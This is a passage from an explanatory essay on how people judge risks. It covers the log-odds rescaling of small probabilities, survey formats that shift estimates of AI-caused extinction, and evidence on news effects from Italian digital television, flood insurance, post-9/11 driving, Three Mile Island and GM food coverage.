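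log-odds of the estimate = λ × log-odds of the truth + (1 − λ) × log-odds of the prior

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The step from 1 to 2 per cent is much larger on the log-odds scale than the step from 50 to 51 per cent, and people seem to treat the two steps in roughly this way. The prior is the figure a person would give if she knew nothing about the particular case. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much she relies on what she knows about the case. At 1 she gives the true figure, and at 0 she always gives the prior.

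Suppose the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the prior is 10 per cent and λ is 0.6. The odds of the risk are 1 to 9,999 and the odds of the prior are 1 to 9, so their natural logarithms are −9.21 and −2.20. The log-odds of the estimate are therefore 0.6 × (−9.21) + 0.4 × (−2.20), or −6.41, which is a probability of about 1 in 600. The estimate is more than 16 times too high, even though the calculation includes no effect from news coverage.

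The same person would estimate a true probability of 60 per cent at about 35 per cent. She overestimates rare events by a larger factor as they get rarer. She would put a one-in-a-million risk at about 1 in 9,600, roughly a hundred times too high.

She need not be foolish to make this error. When knowledge is unreliable, moving an estimate part of the way toward a sensible prior reduces the average error. But a prior of 10 per cent is too high for most ways of dying. If her prior were 1 in 100,000, she would put the 1-in-10,000 risk at about 1 in 25,000, which is too low. The adjustment inflates a small risk only when the prior is larger than the risk.

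### Guesses about populations

Much of the evidence comes from questions about the make-up of a country's population, where researchers can check the answers. In two polls, YouGov asked Americans to guess what percentage of adults belong to each of 43 groups. The table shows four of the groups and what the formula gives for each, with a prior of 50 per cent and a λ of 0.25.

| Group | True share | Average estimate | Formula |
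|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 0.6% | 21% | 22% |
| Muslims | 1% | 27% | 24% |
| Gays and lesbians | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Bisexuals | 4% | 29% | 31% |

The fit is close, but those values of λ and the prior suit these four groups. All four are small, so they cannot show whether people also underestimate large groups. Averaging also inflates the estimates somewhat. If nine people in ten put a group at 1 per cent and the tenth says 50 per cent because they have no idea, the average is 5.9 per cent.

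A more demanding test needs large groups as well as small ones. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, used two public datasets with estimates from 14 countries. Americans, for example, greatly overestimate the shares of immigrants, Muslims and Latinos but underestimate the shares of white people and Christians. Landy and colleagues found that these errors closely matched those people make in laboratory tasks about quantities of every kind. This general pattern explained most of the error for the politically sensitive groups, which commentators had blamed on xenophobia or media bias. Weisberg's summary for the Psychonomic Society, *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, concludes that the data contain no evidence of topic-specific bias beyond this general pattern.

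Newspapers and television may, though, exaggerate minorities in general, which would also raise estimates for small groups and produce much the same curve. Groups that nobody reports on can help separate the two explanations. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, analysed about 100,000 estimates from 22 countries and also asked about non-political matters, such as how many Americans hold a valid passport or own a washing machine. People made the same kind of error about these as about racial groups. The general model also did far better than explanations based on attitudes to particular groups.

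These surveys are good evidence that rescaling exists and is large, but they don't establish that it is equally strong for harms. A share of the population is a different quantity from the chance of dying in a flood, and few of the shares in these surveys are as small as the annual risk of most dramatic deaths. If the values in the table applied to harms, people would estimate a 1-in-10,000 risk at 9 per cent.

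### Not knowing what to answer

If uncertainty causes the pull toward the middle, the people who are least sure of their answers should show it most. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, measured this uncertainty directly, defining it as a person's doubt about whether her answer or choice is the best one for her. In experiments on gambles, belief formation and economic forecasts, the more uncertain participants responded less to the actual probabilities and stayed closer to an intermediate answer. Making a problem more complex had a similar effect.

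In the formula, uncertainty lowers λ. Suppose two people have a prior of 50 per cent and the same information about a risk of 5 per cent. The confident one, with a λ of 0.8, would estimate the risk at about 9 per cent, and the unsure one, with a λ of 0.4, at about 24 per cent. A researcher surveying them could easily mistake the second person for the more frightened one.

Doubt about how to process information is enough to make people misjudge small probabilities, even when the information is complete. Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) explain that people who have trouble applying Bayes' rule, the formula for using evidence to revise a probability, may put more weight on a mental default, which is often fifty-fifty. Enke and Graeber give the example of Barack Obama, whose intelligence officers told him in April 2011 that the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound in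 Pakistan was between 30 and 95 per cent. Obama replied, "This is 50:50," which Enke and Graeber read as a way of saying "I don't know".

Psychologists Preston and Baratta found similar behaviour in 1948, long before anyone measured cognitive uncertainty. They auctioned chances of winning a prize, and bidders paid too much for small chances and too little for large ones. Professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology did the same. The bidders knew the exact odds, so nothing they had read could have misled them about the odds. But overpaying for a known chance is a different error from overestimating an unknown one, and the two may have different causes.

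### Telling rescaling from a media effect

Rescaling and news coverage both predict high estimates for tornado deaths, which are rare and heavily covered. The two explanations predict different estimates when two harms are equally common but newspapers cover one far more than the other. Rescaling alone predicts the same estimate for both, provided that people are equally unsure about them and fall back on the same prior, while a media effect predicts a higher estimate for the one covered more. This is why the researchers in Oregon looked at how far each cause lay above or below a curve, and why comparing estimates with death records alone cannot show that coverage misled anyone.

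Coverage should push up estimates of common harms that are often reported, while rescaling should push them down. The Oregon students' estimate for homicide was less than half the true figure, which suggests that rescaling had the stronger effect. Coverage may still have raised their estimate, since they might have guessed even lower without the newspapers.

News could also change λ. A person who follows crime reports closely may feel surer of her answer and rely less on the prior, whether or not she has learned anything true from them. Comparisons of heavy and light news readers are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also ask how certain people are.

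Rescaling can also hide a real media effect. If a month of alarming coverage convinces the woman who puts a 1-in-10,000 risk at 1 in 600 that the risk is ten times larger, her estimate rises only to about 1 in 150, or four times its earlier value, because λ shrinks the change. With a λ of 0.25, her estimate would less than double. A small shift in people's estimates may therefore reflect a large shift in what they believe.

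This matters less for Pachur's reanalysis of the causes-of-death data, because it compared ranks. If rescaling is equally strong for every cause, it moves the estimates closer together but doesn't change their order. It could change the order only if people were much less certain about some causes than others, or had different priors for them.

### Percentages, odds and reference events

Surveys often ask people to express a belief as a number, and the format of that number can affect the answer more than the belief does. If a questionnaire accepts only whole percentages, someone who gives a disaster one chance in a million must answer 0 or 1 per cent, and 1 per cent is 10,000 times their actual estimate. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review, suggests using expected frequencies, such as 3 in 100,000, for probabilities below 1 per cent, where percentages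 would need decimals.

The review also warns against comparing risks written as "1 in X", because some readers see that 700 is more than 500 and conclude that a 1-in-700 risk is larger than a 1-in-500 risk. It recommends giving the same probability in more than one format.

The choice of summary statistic can also affect how high public estimates appear. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 per cent, but the median was about 15 per cent.

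Evidence on answer formats comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. According to Bridget Williams and the institute, the survey put a subset of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. The respondents gave a median probability of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

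The institute then asked the same people again, using a different format. It first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

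No study of news coverage has reported nearly as large a change in estimates. However, the institute changed the format and the reference events at the same time, so the survey cannot show how much each contributed.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the survey in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He thinks many people don't distinguish between 2 per cent and 1 in 300,000, because almost nothing in daily life has such a low probability. But in a follow-up, the institute removed the lowest-probability events from the list and found that several respondents were just choosing the lowest number on offer. Karger says they may have had no idea of the scale, or may have been trying to say that the risk was very low.

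Under rescaling, one belief could lead to both sets of answers. Suppose someone privately believes extinction has a chance of one in a million, and her λ is 0.25. If she is asked for a percentage, she falls back on 50 per cent and answers about 3 per cent. If she first reads a list of very unlikely events, she falls back on 1 in 10 million and answers about 1 in 5.6 million. Neither answer matches her belief, and the two differ by a factor of more than 170,000 although that belief has not changed. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows what the respondents privately believed, or whether they had a definite probability in mind.

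The lower answers may not be more accurate. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, which implies a chance of about 1 in 13,000 of dying out in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. An answer of 1 in 15 million therefore implies that humanity is more than a thousand times less likely to die out than a typical mammal species. That may be right, since humans are numerous and live nearly everywhere, but it is a strong claim that few respondents probably meant to make.

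People can also give high answers without meaning to. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and then put it at about 15 per cent. Someone who read only the number would think she was alarmed.

Researchers can test which question formats work by asking about events with known base rates, and the institute has begun to do this. In September 2024 Karger reported early signs that some formats produce more accurate answers about unlikely events, but the experiment had reached only a few hundred people. In the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. Here the reference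 event raised the estimate, so reference events don't always lower answers. One person's guess proves little, and it remains uncertain whether a format that improves answers about wasps would also improve answers about extinction.

The institute had not yet tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. Its staff expected a smaller effect on both groups because experts had mostly settled their views already and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

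Researchers studying the news can learn very little from the level of an estimate in a single survey, because a different form might have produced a number hundreds of thousands of times smaller. It is safer to compare two groups that answer the same question on the same form when only one has seen extra coverage, because the form cannot explain a difference between them. Even then, respondents who use "2 per cent" to mean "very unlikely" might move to 5 per cent because they are more worried, without believing that such events happen more often.

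### Rare events that people never meet

People also make the opposite error and treat unlikely events as impossible, especially when they learn about a risk from their own experience.

In 2004 Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared two ways of learning about a gamble. Half of their 100 participants read a description of it. The other half drew from two decks on a computer, as many times as they liked, before making one choice that counted. In one problem the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average, 3.2 points. Among those who read the description, 64 per cent accepted the certain loss. Only 28 per cent of those who drew from the decks did, and the rest of that group gambled as though the large loss would not happen.

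Many participants had probably never seen the rare outcome. They typically made only about 15 draws in total, and someone who draws seven times from a deck with a 10 per cent chance of a large loss has a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of never drawing the loss.

A 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people, confirmed that people choose differently when they learn probabilities from experience than when they read a description of them. Small samples were the most important cause. The difference persisted even when the draws people saw matched the true probabilities almost exactly, so bad luck in sampling isn't the whole explanation. Its size also depended on the options, including whether one was completely safe.

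Outside the laboratory, the samples are years of a person's life. If a town has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flood each year, the chance that ten years pass without one is

(1 − 0.01)¹⁰ = 0.904

so about 90 per cent of people with a ten-year memory will remember no flood. Even after 50 years the figure is 61 per cent. Those who judge by what they remember will put the risk at zero, while someone who remembers one flood in ten years will put it at 10 per cent a year, ten times too high. If the people live in separate towns with independent floods, these errors cancel out and the average estimate is right, although hardly anybody's own estimate is. In a single town the errors don't cancel, because a flood reaches everyone or no one. The whole town will be too relaxed for decades, and then perhaps too worried for some years afterwards.

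These experiments measured choices, but people can neglect a rare event when they act and still overestimate its probability when asked for a number. In 2009 Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam reported experiments that measured both, in which participants overestimated the probability of a rare outcome yet chose as if it deserved little weight. In a field study in Israel, they found that just after a suicide bombing, people thought the risk of another was lower but behaved more cautiously. Researchers who surveyed only estimates would have missed that caution, and behaviour alone would have suggested that people thought the danger had risen.

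The news is one of the few ways someone in a town that hasn't flooded can learn that floods happen. If a newspaper covers a thousand towns like hers, each with a 1 per cent risk of flooding per year, it will have about a hundred floods to report in ten years. To recover the right figure, she has to divide the hundred floods by 10,000, the number of towns multiplied by the number of years. If she remembers the floods but not the 9,900 uneventful years, her estimate will go from zero to far too high.

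## What happens to beliefs when news exposure changes

People who follow a lot of crime news tend to worry more about crime. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Experiences With Local Crime News* (2024), 33 per cent of frequent followers were extremely or very concerned, compared with 10 per cent of those who rarely or never follow it.

Pew Research Center warns that people who were already worried may be more likely to seek out such news. That alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a fifth of people are very concerned about crime, and half of them often follow crime news, compared with a quarter of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, 100 concerned ones and 200 others will follow it often, so a third of the frequent followers will be very concerned even if the news has never changed anyone's mind.

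Local crime could also lead people both to worry and to follow the news. According to the Washington Informer, 45 per cent of Black Americans often get local crime news, a higher rate than among Hispanic, white or Asian Americans, and they are also particularly concerned about crime. If they live with more crime on average, they have more reason to follow crime news and to worry. Better evidence comes from cases where people's exposure to news changed for reasons unrelated to their fears.

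### Italy's switch to digital television

Until 2008, Italians could watch only about seven national television channels for free. Six of them had about 85 per cent of the audience. Three belonged to Rai, the public broadcaster, and three to Mediaset, the company of Silvio Berlusconi, who was prime minister for much of the decade. News programmes on these six channels carried on average twice as many crime stories as those on La7, the seventh channel. Rai 1 broadcast about 73 crime items a month, 18 times as many as the main public channel in Germany, and differences in murder rates do not explain the gap.

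Between November 2008 and June 2012, Italy switched off the analogue signal one area at a time, and viewers gained more than 50 free channels. The dates depended on the similarity of transmission equipment from the 1950s. Mastrorocco and Minale (2018), in *News Media and Crime Perceptions*, found that regions that switched early and late had similar crime rates, incomes and unemployment. They could therefore estimate

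effect of the switch = change in concern where television had switched − change in concern where it had not

If concern fell by 8 points in one region after the switch, and by 3 points over the same period in a region that had not yet switched, the switch would account for 5 points of the drop.

The switch directly reduced the six old channels' share of the prime-time audience by 8 to 9 percentage points. About 95 per cent of viewing on the new channels was on those that broadcast no news, and the most popular content was films and series. The average viewer's exposure to crime news fell by 8.4 items a month, or about 12 per cent.

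Each year, Italy's statistics agency asked people to name up to three priority problems for the country, and 57 per cent of the roughly 139,000 respondents between 2007 and 2010 named crime. The fall in this share after the switch was not statistically significant in the population as a whole. However, the share fell by 4.6 percentage points among people aged 50 to 65, and by 5.2 points, from an average of 62 per cent, among those over 65. The effect was close to zero for people under 50.

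Older Italians watched more television and used the internet, radio and newspapers less, so a change in television programming should have affected them most. The effect also grew by 1.5 points for every extra half-hour of daily viewing. Mastrorocco and Minale found no significant fall in the year before a region switched, and none among the 5 per cent of people who never watched television. These checks make it hard to attribute the result to anything other than television.

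The effect is surprisingly large for a small change in exposure. A 12 per cent cut in crime news reduced the share of over-50s who named crime as a concern by about 8 per cent. If the effect were proportional, removing all crime news would cut that share by about two-thirds, which is hard to believe. Older viewers may have lost more crime news than the average viewer, and the estimate is uncertain. When Mastrorocco and Minale ignored how many months had passed since the switch, the reduction was only about 5 per cent.

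This is good evidence that news affects concern about crime, but the survey did not measure how common people thought crime was. Some evidence does suggest that the coverage had distorted people's views. About 80 per cent of Italians believed crime was rising when recorded crime was stable or falling, and Mastrorocco and Minale found that concern followed the crime rate more closely after the switch.

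### Floods on the local news

American flood insurance provides a similar test that measures what people did instead of what they told an interviewer. Ordinary home insurance doesn't cover floods, so homeowners decide every year whether to buy a separate policy, nearly always through a federal programme. A flood does not raise the premium, so if more people buy insurance after one, they have probably changed their minds about the risk or started thinking about it.

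Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched the programme's flood insurance records to floods that the president had declared disasters. In flooded communities, the number of policies per person rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood and was 9 per cent above its pre-flood level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years the increase was no longer distinguishable from zero.

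Local television made it possible to study people who had only heard about a flood. Each American county belongs to a television market with its own local news. The Minneapolis market, for example, extends more than 400 miles, from the Iowa border almost to Canada. Stations in a market with a major flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. In communities that shared a market with a flooded one but did not flood themselves, the number of flood insurance policies rose by about 3 per cent and stayed higher for five or six years. In flooded communities, the number was about 9 per cent higher a year after the flood.

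Within a media market, people responded as strongly to distant floods as to nearby ones. Communities close to the flood but in a different market mostly did not respond, except in the very nearest county. People also did not respond more when the flood hit the county whose history of flooding most resembled their own. This is probably the closest thing outside the laboratory to a test with uninformative coverage, because a flood hundreds of miles away on a different river is very weak evidence about the risk to one's own house.

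Television may not explain the whole increase in flood insurance, because people in the same television market may also have friends in the flooded towns. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, learning through social networks led to about 81,000 extra policies in unflooded counties over three years. Insurers also have an incentive to advertise after a flood because they earn money on every policy. Some people who receive federal disaster aid have to buy flood insurance, which could explain much of the increase in flooded communities, but not the increase in places that received no aid.

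Gallagher tested whether homeowners were behaving like good statisticians, using the model

estimated yearly risk = (weighted number of floods + α) ÷ (weighted number of years + α + β)

where α and β represent what a homeowner believed before seeing any records. Each year counts for δ times as much as the year after it. If δ is 1, a flood forty years ago matters as much as last year's. If δ is 0.9, a flood ten years ago counts only about a third as much as one this year. The model with δ at 1 predicted a smaller jump and a slower decline than actually occurred, and the versions that fitted best all had δ below 1.

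Flood insurance may fall back because homeowners forget old floods or because the people who remember them move away. It fell back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, but counties where more people moved in each year showed no clear difference. The decline therefore doesn't prove that a news story's effect wears off in individual viewers.

An unjustified response to news does not necessarily make people worse off. Most specialists think that too few Americans have flood insurance, so a report about a flood with no bearing on their own risk may lead some homeowners to buy insurance they need. Others may buy insurance they don't need, particularly as premiums are 30 to 40 per cent higher than expected losses.

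### Driving after 11 September

The best-known claim that fear of a dramatic risk can kill people comes from Gigerenzer's *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006). Gigerenzer estimated that 1,595 Americans died on the road in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they were trying to avoid flying, six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

Air travel was 20 per cent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12 per cent down in December. Driving increased, most of all on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. Traffic on them had been growing by 1 per cent a year before the September 11 attacks, and in the last three months of 2001 it was 5.2 per cent higher than a year earlier.

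To count the deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000, and added nine because 2001 had been running slightly above average before the attacks. There were 317 more crashes than this in the last three months of 2001, and 1,188 more in the first nine months of 2002. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, so

extra deaths = (317 + 1,188) × 1.06 = 1,595

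The calculation attributes every crash above the baseline to the attacks. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* discusses whether the argument rests on the ecological fallacy, which means inferring what individuals did from population totals. National figures cannot show that the people who died would otherwise have flown.

Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, describe a more specific challenge from Su and colleagues. American driving had grown by about 2.9 per cent a year since 1970, so the 2.9 per cent growth in late 2001 was not unusual. Su and colleagues found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs had also risen. They concluded that people had driven worse because of stress, rather than driving more out of fear.

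However, their test used only nine monthly driving totals, so it could easily have missed an increase. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer later examined each state separately. Monthly driving rose by an average of 27.2 miles per inhabitant in late 2001, compared with 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Driving increased most in states with many miles of highway or many cars per inhabitant. Deaths rose where driving did, and closeness to New York mattered less.

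*Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) also found an increase in deaths, and a larger one. After allowing for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, it estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in total. That makes about 980 deaths in the last three months of 2001, almost three times the 336 that follow from Gigerenzer's figures. Road deaths therefore probably rose because of the attacks, but the precise figure of 1,595 depends on the choice of baseline.

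Fear may not be the only reason Americans drove instead of flying after the September 11 attacks. New security checks made flying slower and less convenient, which would have put off some travellers even if they thought it was safe. People can also become more cautious without raising their estimates of the risk, as Israelis did after suicide bombings. Almost every American saw coverage of the attacks, so researchers cannot compare those who saw it with those who did not.

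Attacks elsewhere had different effects. After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and road deaths also fell. Ayton and colleagues found that in the months after bombs killed 52 people on London's public transport in July 2005, underground journeys were 7.1 per cent lower than predicted and cycling was 10.6 per cent higher. In the second half of that year, 214 more cyclists were killed or injured than predicted, an excess of 15.4 per cent, while casualties in cars did not increase. The excess in cyclist casualties is only just statistically significant, but the contrast with Madrid makes sense if the harm depends on people's alternatives as well as their fear.

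### Opinion after an air crash

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board in the deadliest American air disaster since 2001. About a week later, pollsters asked 1,112 adults how safe they considered various ways of travelling. *Americans' confidence in air travel safety dips slightly after Washington plane crash* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that 64 per cent called flying very or somewhat safe, down from 71 per cent a year earlier. The share who called it unsafe rose from 12 per cent to about 20 per cent.

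The poll had a margin of error of 4.1 points. If the earlier one had a similar margin, the margin for the difference between them is nearly 6 points, so the 7-point fall is only just outside it. The earlier poll may also be a poor baseline because, as Newsday points out, it followed an incident in which a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. If some people were already nervous, the fall understates the effect of the collision.

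Politics also affected some of the answers. In AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025), confidence in federal agencies to maintain air safety fell from 62 to 55 per cent. The fall came from Democrats, whose confidence dropped from 73 to 60 per cent after a change of administration. That question was about the government, but it shows that changes in opinion after a disaster may have other causes.

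Even after weeks of coverage, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought flying was safe. They may have been more mistaken about how it compares with other ways of travelling. About as many considered cars safe as planes, although according to Gigerenzer, driving 12 miles carries roughly the same risk of death as a non-stop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. A single crash cannot explain the similar ratings for cars and planes, because people rated flying only slightly better the year before.

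### When coverage plays a danger down

News can also make people less cautious. In early 2020, Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity hosted the two most popular American cable news programmes, both on Fox News. Carlson warned about Covid from early February, while Hannity at first dismissed the danger. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed Fox News viewers and found that Hannity's viewers changed their behaviour later than other viewers did, and Carlson's viewers earlier. Places where Hannity was more popular relative to Carlson also had more cases and deaths in the first weeks of the pandemic.

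Because viewers choose which host to watch, Bursztyn and colleagues also used local differences in when people watch television. Places where more people usually had the television on during Hannity's time slot, whatever the programme, also had worse outcomes. Both hosts worked for the same conservative channel, so political differences between their viewers are a less likely explanation than they would be in a comparison of Fox News with a rival.

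The two programmes differed in what the hosts told viewers about the virus, which a count of stories would miss. The result also shows why an accurate estimate of one's own risk is not all that matters. Many Americans greatly overestimated their chance of dying from Covid, so a young viewer who believed Hannity might have estimated her own risk more accurately and still passed the virus to her grandparents.

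### How much difference does television make?

Cultivation theory holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it, for instance as more violent than it is. Researchers have tested this since the 1970s, mostly by comparing heavy and light viewers. In a meta-analysis of 3,842 results from 406 independent samples, the average correlation between viewing and beliefs was 0.107. If half the population were heavy viewers and half held a given belief, that correlation would mean that about 55 per cent of heavy viewers held it, compared with 45 per cent of light viewers.

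The average link between television viewing and beliefs has changed little over the decades, despite the arrival of cable, recording and streaming. But smaller samples gave larger effects, which often happens when researchers don't publish small studies that find nothing, so the true average may be lower. Total viewing also predicted beliefs better than viewing of particular genres. This fits poorly with the idea that crime coverage makes people think crime is common, because viewing of crime programmes should then be the better predictor.

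Heavy viewers also differ from other people in ways that could affect their beliefs. In the Italian survey, people who watched more than average were five years older, on average, than the rest, and 36 per cent of them had jobs, compared with 56 per cent of the rest. The correlation could therefore overstate the effect of television. It could also understate it, if light viewers pick up the same ideas from friends who watch more.

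Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023) did a similar analysis for social media in *Cultivation and social media*, using 460 results from 66 samples, and found an average of 0.123. Exposure to specific kinds of content was more strongly related to beliefs than general social media use was. Both averages combine many attitudes and beliefs, so they do not show how much a person's estimate of the number of murders would change.

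### Beliefs about society and about oneself

The impersonal impact hypothesis, proposed in 1984, could explain why studies of the media and risk disagree. Under this hypothesis, news changes people's beliefs about society, such as how common or important a problem is, but not their beliefs about their own risk. The three studies that introduced the hypothesis supported this distinction.

American opinion about crime fits the hypothesis well. *Fewer Americans View Crime as Serious Issue, Poll Finds* (Davis Vanguard, 2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 49 per cent called crime in the United States very or extremely serious, but only 12 per cent said the same of crime in their own area. Gallup's Lydia Saad explains that people know their neighbourhoods from direct experience and rely on the media to judge everywhere else. But both answers could be accurate if serious crime is concentrated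 in a few places, because most people could then truthfully call it a national problem that doesn't affect their own area.

The Italian data provide a better test because they show what happened when exposure changed. Older people's concern about crime as a national problem began to fall within months of the switch to digital television. Households' ratings of the risk of crime in their own area, on a scale from 1 to 4, also fell, but the change became statistically significant only two years later. Mastrorocco and Minale suggest that people give more weight to direct experience when they judge local crime. The difference in timing may also be partly due to the measurements, because the two questions used different scales and the local one did not separate older people from younger ones. Still, the fall in local ratings does not fit the strict hypothesis, which predicts no local effect at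 all.

Flood insurance is even harder to reconcile with the strict version, because homeowners who bought a policy after seeing someone else's flood on television were paying to protect their own houses. Perhaps beliefs about personal risk resist news coverage only where people have plenty of experience of their own. Most people have walked through their neighbourhood thousands of times without being robbed, but few have experienced enough floods to judge the risk to their home.

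For catastrophic risks, the distinction between risk to society and risk to oneself largely disappears. Someone who believes that a nuclear war is likely to kill most of the population can't easily believe that she is in no danger from it, although she can believe that burglary is common in her country but rare on her street.

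## New technologies and disasters that have never happened

When people judge how common a familiar cause of death is, they can draw on deaths among people they know, which may be why coverage has so little visible effect on their estimates. They have no such deaths to draw on for a new technology or an unprecedented disaster. Most of what they have heard about these risks comes from the news, fiction, or other people who got it there, so coverage ought to affect their estimates more.

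Agenda-setting is the tendency of news to influence which issues people consider important. *Relationship Between Media Coverage and Measles-Mumps-Rubella (MMR) Vaccination Uptake in Denmark* reports that this effect is minimal for issues that affect people directly, such as rising petrol prices, and strong for abstract ones, such as trade deficits. The study also found that Danish vaccination rates followed coverage between 1998 and 2004, when the news concentrated on possible adverse reactions. Few parents could judge that danger from their own experience. But this is a correlation from one period, and the role of experience is the researchers' hypothesis.

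### Does more coverage mean more opposition?

In the early 1980s the sociologist Allan Mazur proposed that opposition to a disputed technology rises with the quantity of coverage. *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media* (Gutteling, 2005) quotes the hypothesis as "media attention tends to elicit a conservative public bias", meaning a bias towards caution. The coverage need not be hostile. An article that quotes one engineer who thinks a reactor is dangerous and another who thinks it is safe is balanced, but it can still make a reader think about reactor accidents for the first time.

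Nuclear power was the main example. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the accident took up nearly 40 per cent of the evening news in the first week, according to Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media*, which relies on Mazur's 1984 account. Mazur thought the reports were generally accurate and traced most factual errors to government and business sources.

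Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* tracks answers to the Harris poll's question on whether to build more nuclear plants. Support fell during periods of heavy coverage and partly recovered between them.

| Time of poll | What was in the news | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | | 26 points |
| Shortly after it | Heavy coverage of the accident | 1 point |
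| August 1979 | The accident had left the headlines | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | Report of the Kemeny Commission, the official inquiry | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | | 12 points |

This is the pattern Mazur predicted, but coverage was not the only thing that changed. The accident and the commission's report were themselves evidence about reactors, so a person who read a single accurate paragraph about each might have changed her mind in the same way. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a nuclear plant, had also been released 12 days before the accident.

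Opposition to nuclear power had been growing for years before the Three Mile Island accident. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Power Coverage Focused Morbidly on Risk* (1994) reports that 58 per cent of Americans were willing to have a nuclear plant in their community in 1971, and 28 per cent in 1980. A Harris poll in October 1978, five months before the accident, put the figure at 35 per cent. If these polls are comparable, 23 points of the 30-point fall came before the accident. A CBS News and New York Times poll that repeated the question shortly after the accident found almost no further change.

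The accident also had little effect on how safe people thought reactors were. In the week after it, 30 per cent told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", only 2 points more than in October. The share who chose "very safe" fell by 5 points, but the share who chose either "very safe" or "somewhat safe" rose from 64 to 67 per cent. Americans had become less willing to build reactors, but not much more likely to call them unsafe. This may be partly because people saw the accident as confirming what they already believed.

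Mazur's other evidence was indirect. Gutteling explains that Mazur compared the amount of coverage in a given year with signs of public reaction, such as the size of demonstrations or the number of threatening letters. But demonstrations are news, so a large protest movement would produce more coverage even if coverage led no one to protest.

The coverage may not have been balanced. A 13-year study by the Center for Media and Public Affairs found that seven major American news outlets covered nuclear energy with a "predominantly negative spin". If that is right, the public may have responded to the content of the reports rather than their number. Mazur, however, became more confident over time that opposition rises and falls with the volume of reporting, and in 1994 he wrote that there was "considerable documentation" of this.

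*Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) used mock newspaper stories about local hazards to test a related idea, which the paper attributes to Mazur, that technical information alarms people even when experts find it reassuring. In the first experiment, 86 residents of a New Jersey suburb read about leaking barrels of chemicals. The facts about the risk were the same for everyone, but in some stories an official shared them freely, while in others the official withheld information and suggested that residents were silly to worry. Those who read the second version rated the risk slightly more serious, at 4.59 against 4.18 on a six-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

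A second experiment, with 156 people, made the two versions more different by adding an angry public meeting to one and a calm meeting to the other. Participants also had to answer from memory. This time the conflict had a large effect on how serious the risk seemed. In a third experiment, about cleaning up a spill, Sandman and colleagues varied the conflict, the seriousness of the spill and the amount of technical detail. Conflict raised perceived risk, while seriousness and technical detail made very little difference.

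These results are evidence against the idea that technical detail is alarming in itself. They may also explain why coverage of disputed technologies so often seems to alarm readers, since reports on a dispute usually describe people who are angry or distrustful. But participants read only one or two stories, and Mazur's claim is about the effect of weeks of heavy coverage.

### Genetically modified food

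In the spring of 1999 the British press reported heavily on the risks of genetically modified food, and several newspapers campaigned against it. Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The media and genetically modified foods*, used surveys from before, during and after the surge in coverage, which few studies have. Perceived risk rose with the coverage and fell when it declined. Perceived benefits fell and did not recover. Trust in food regulators was unaffected.

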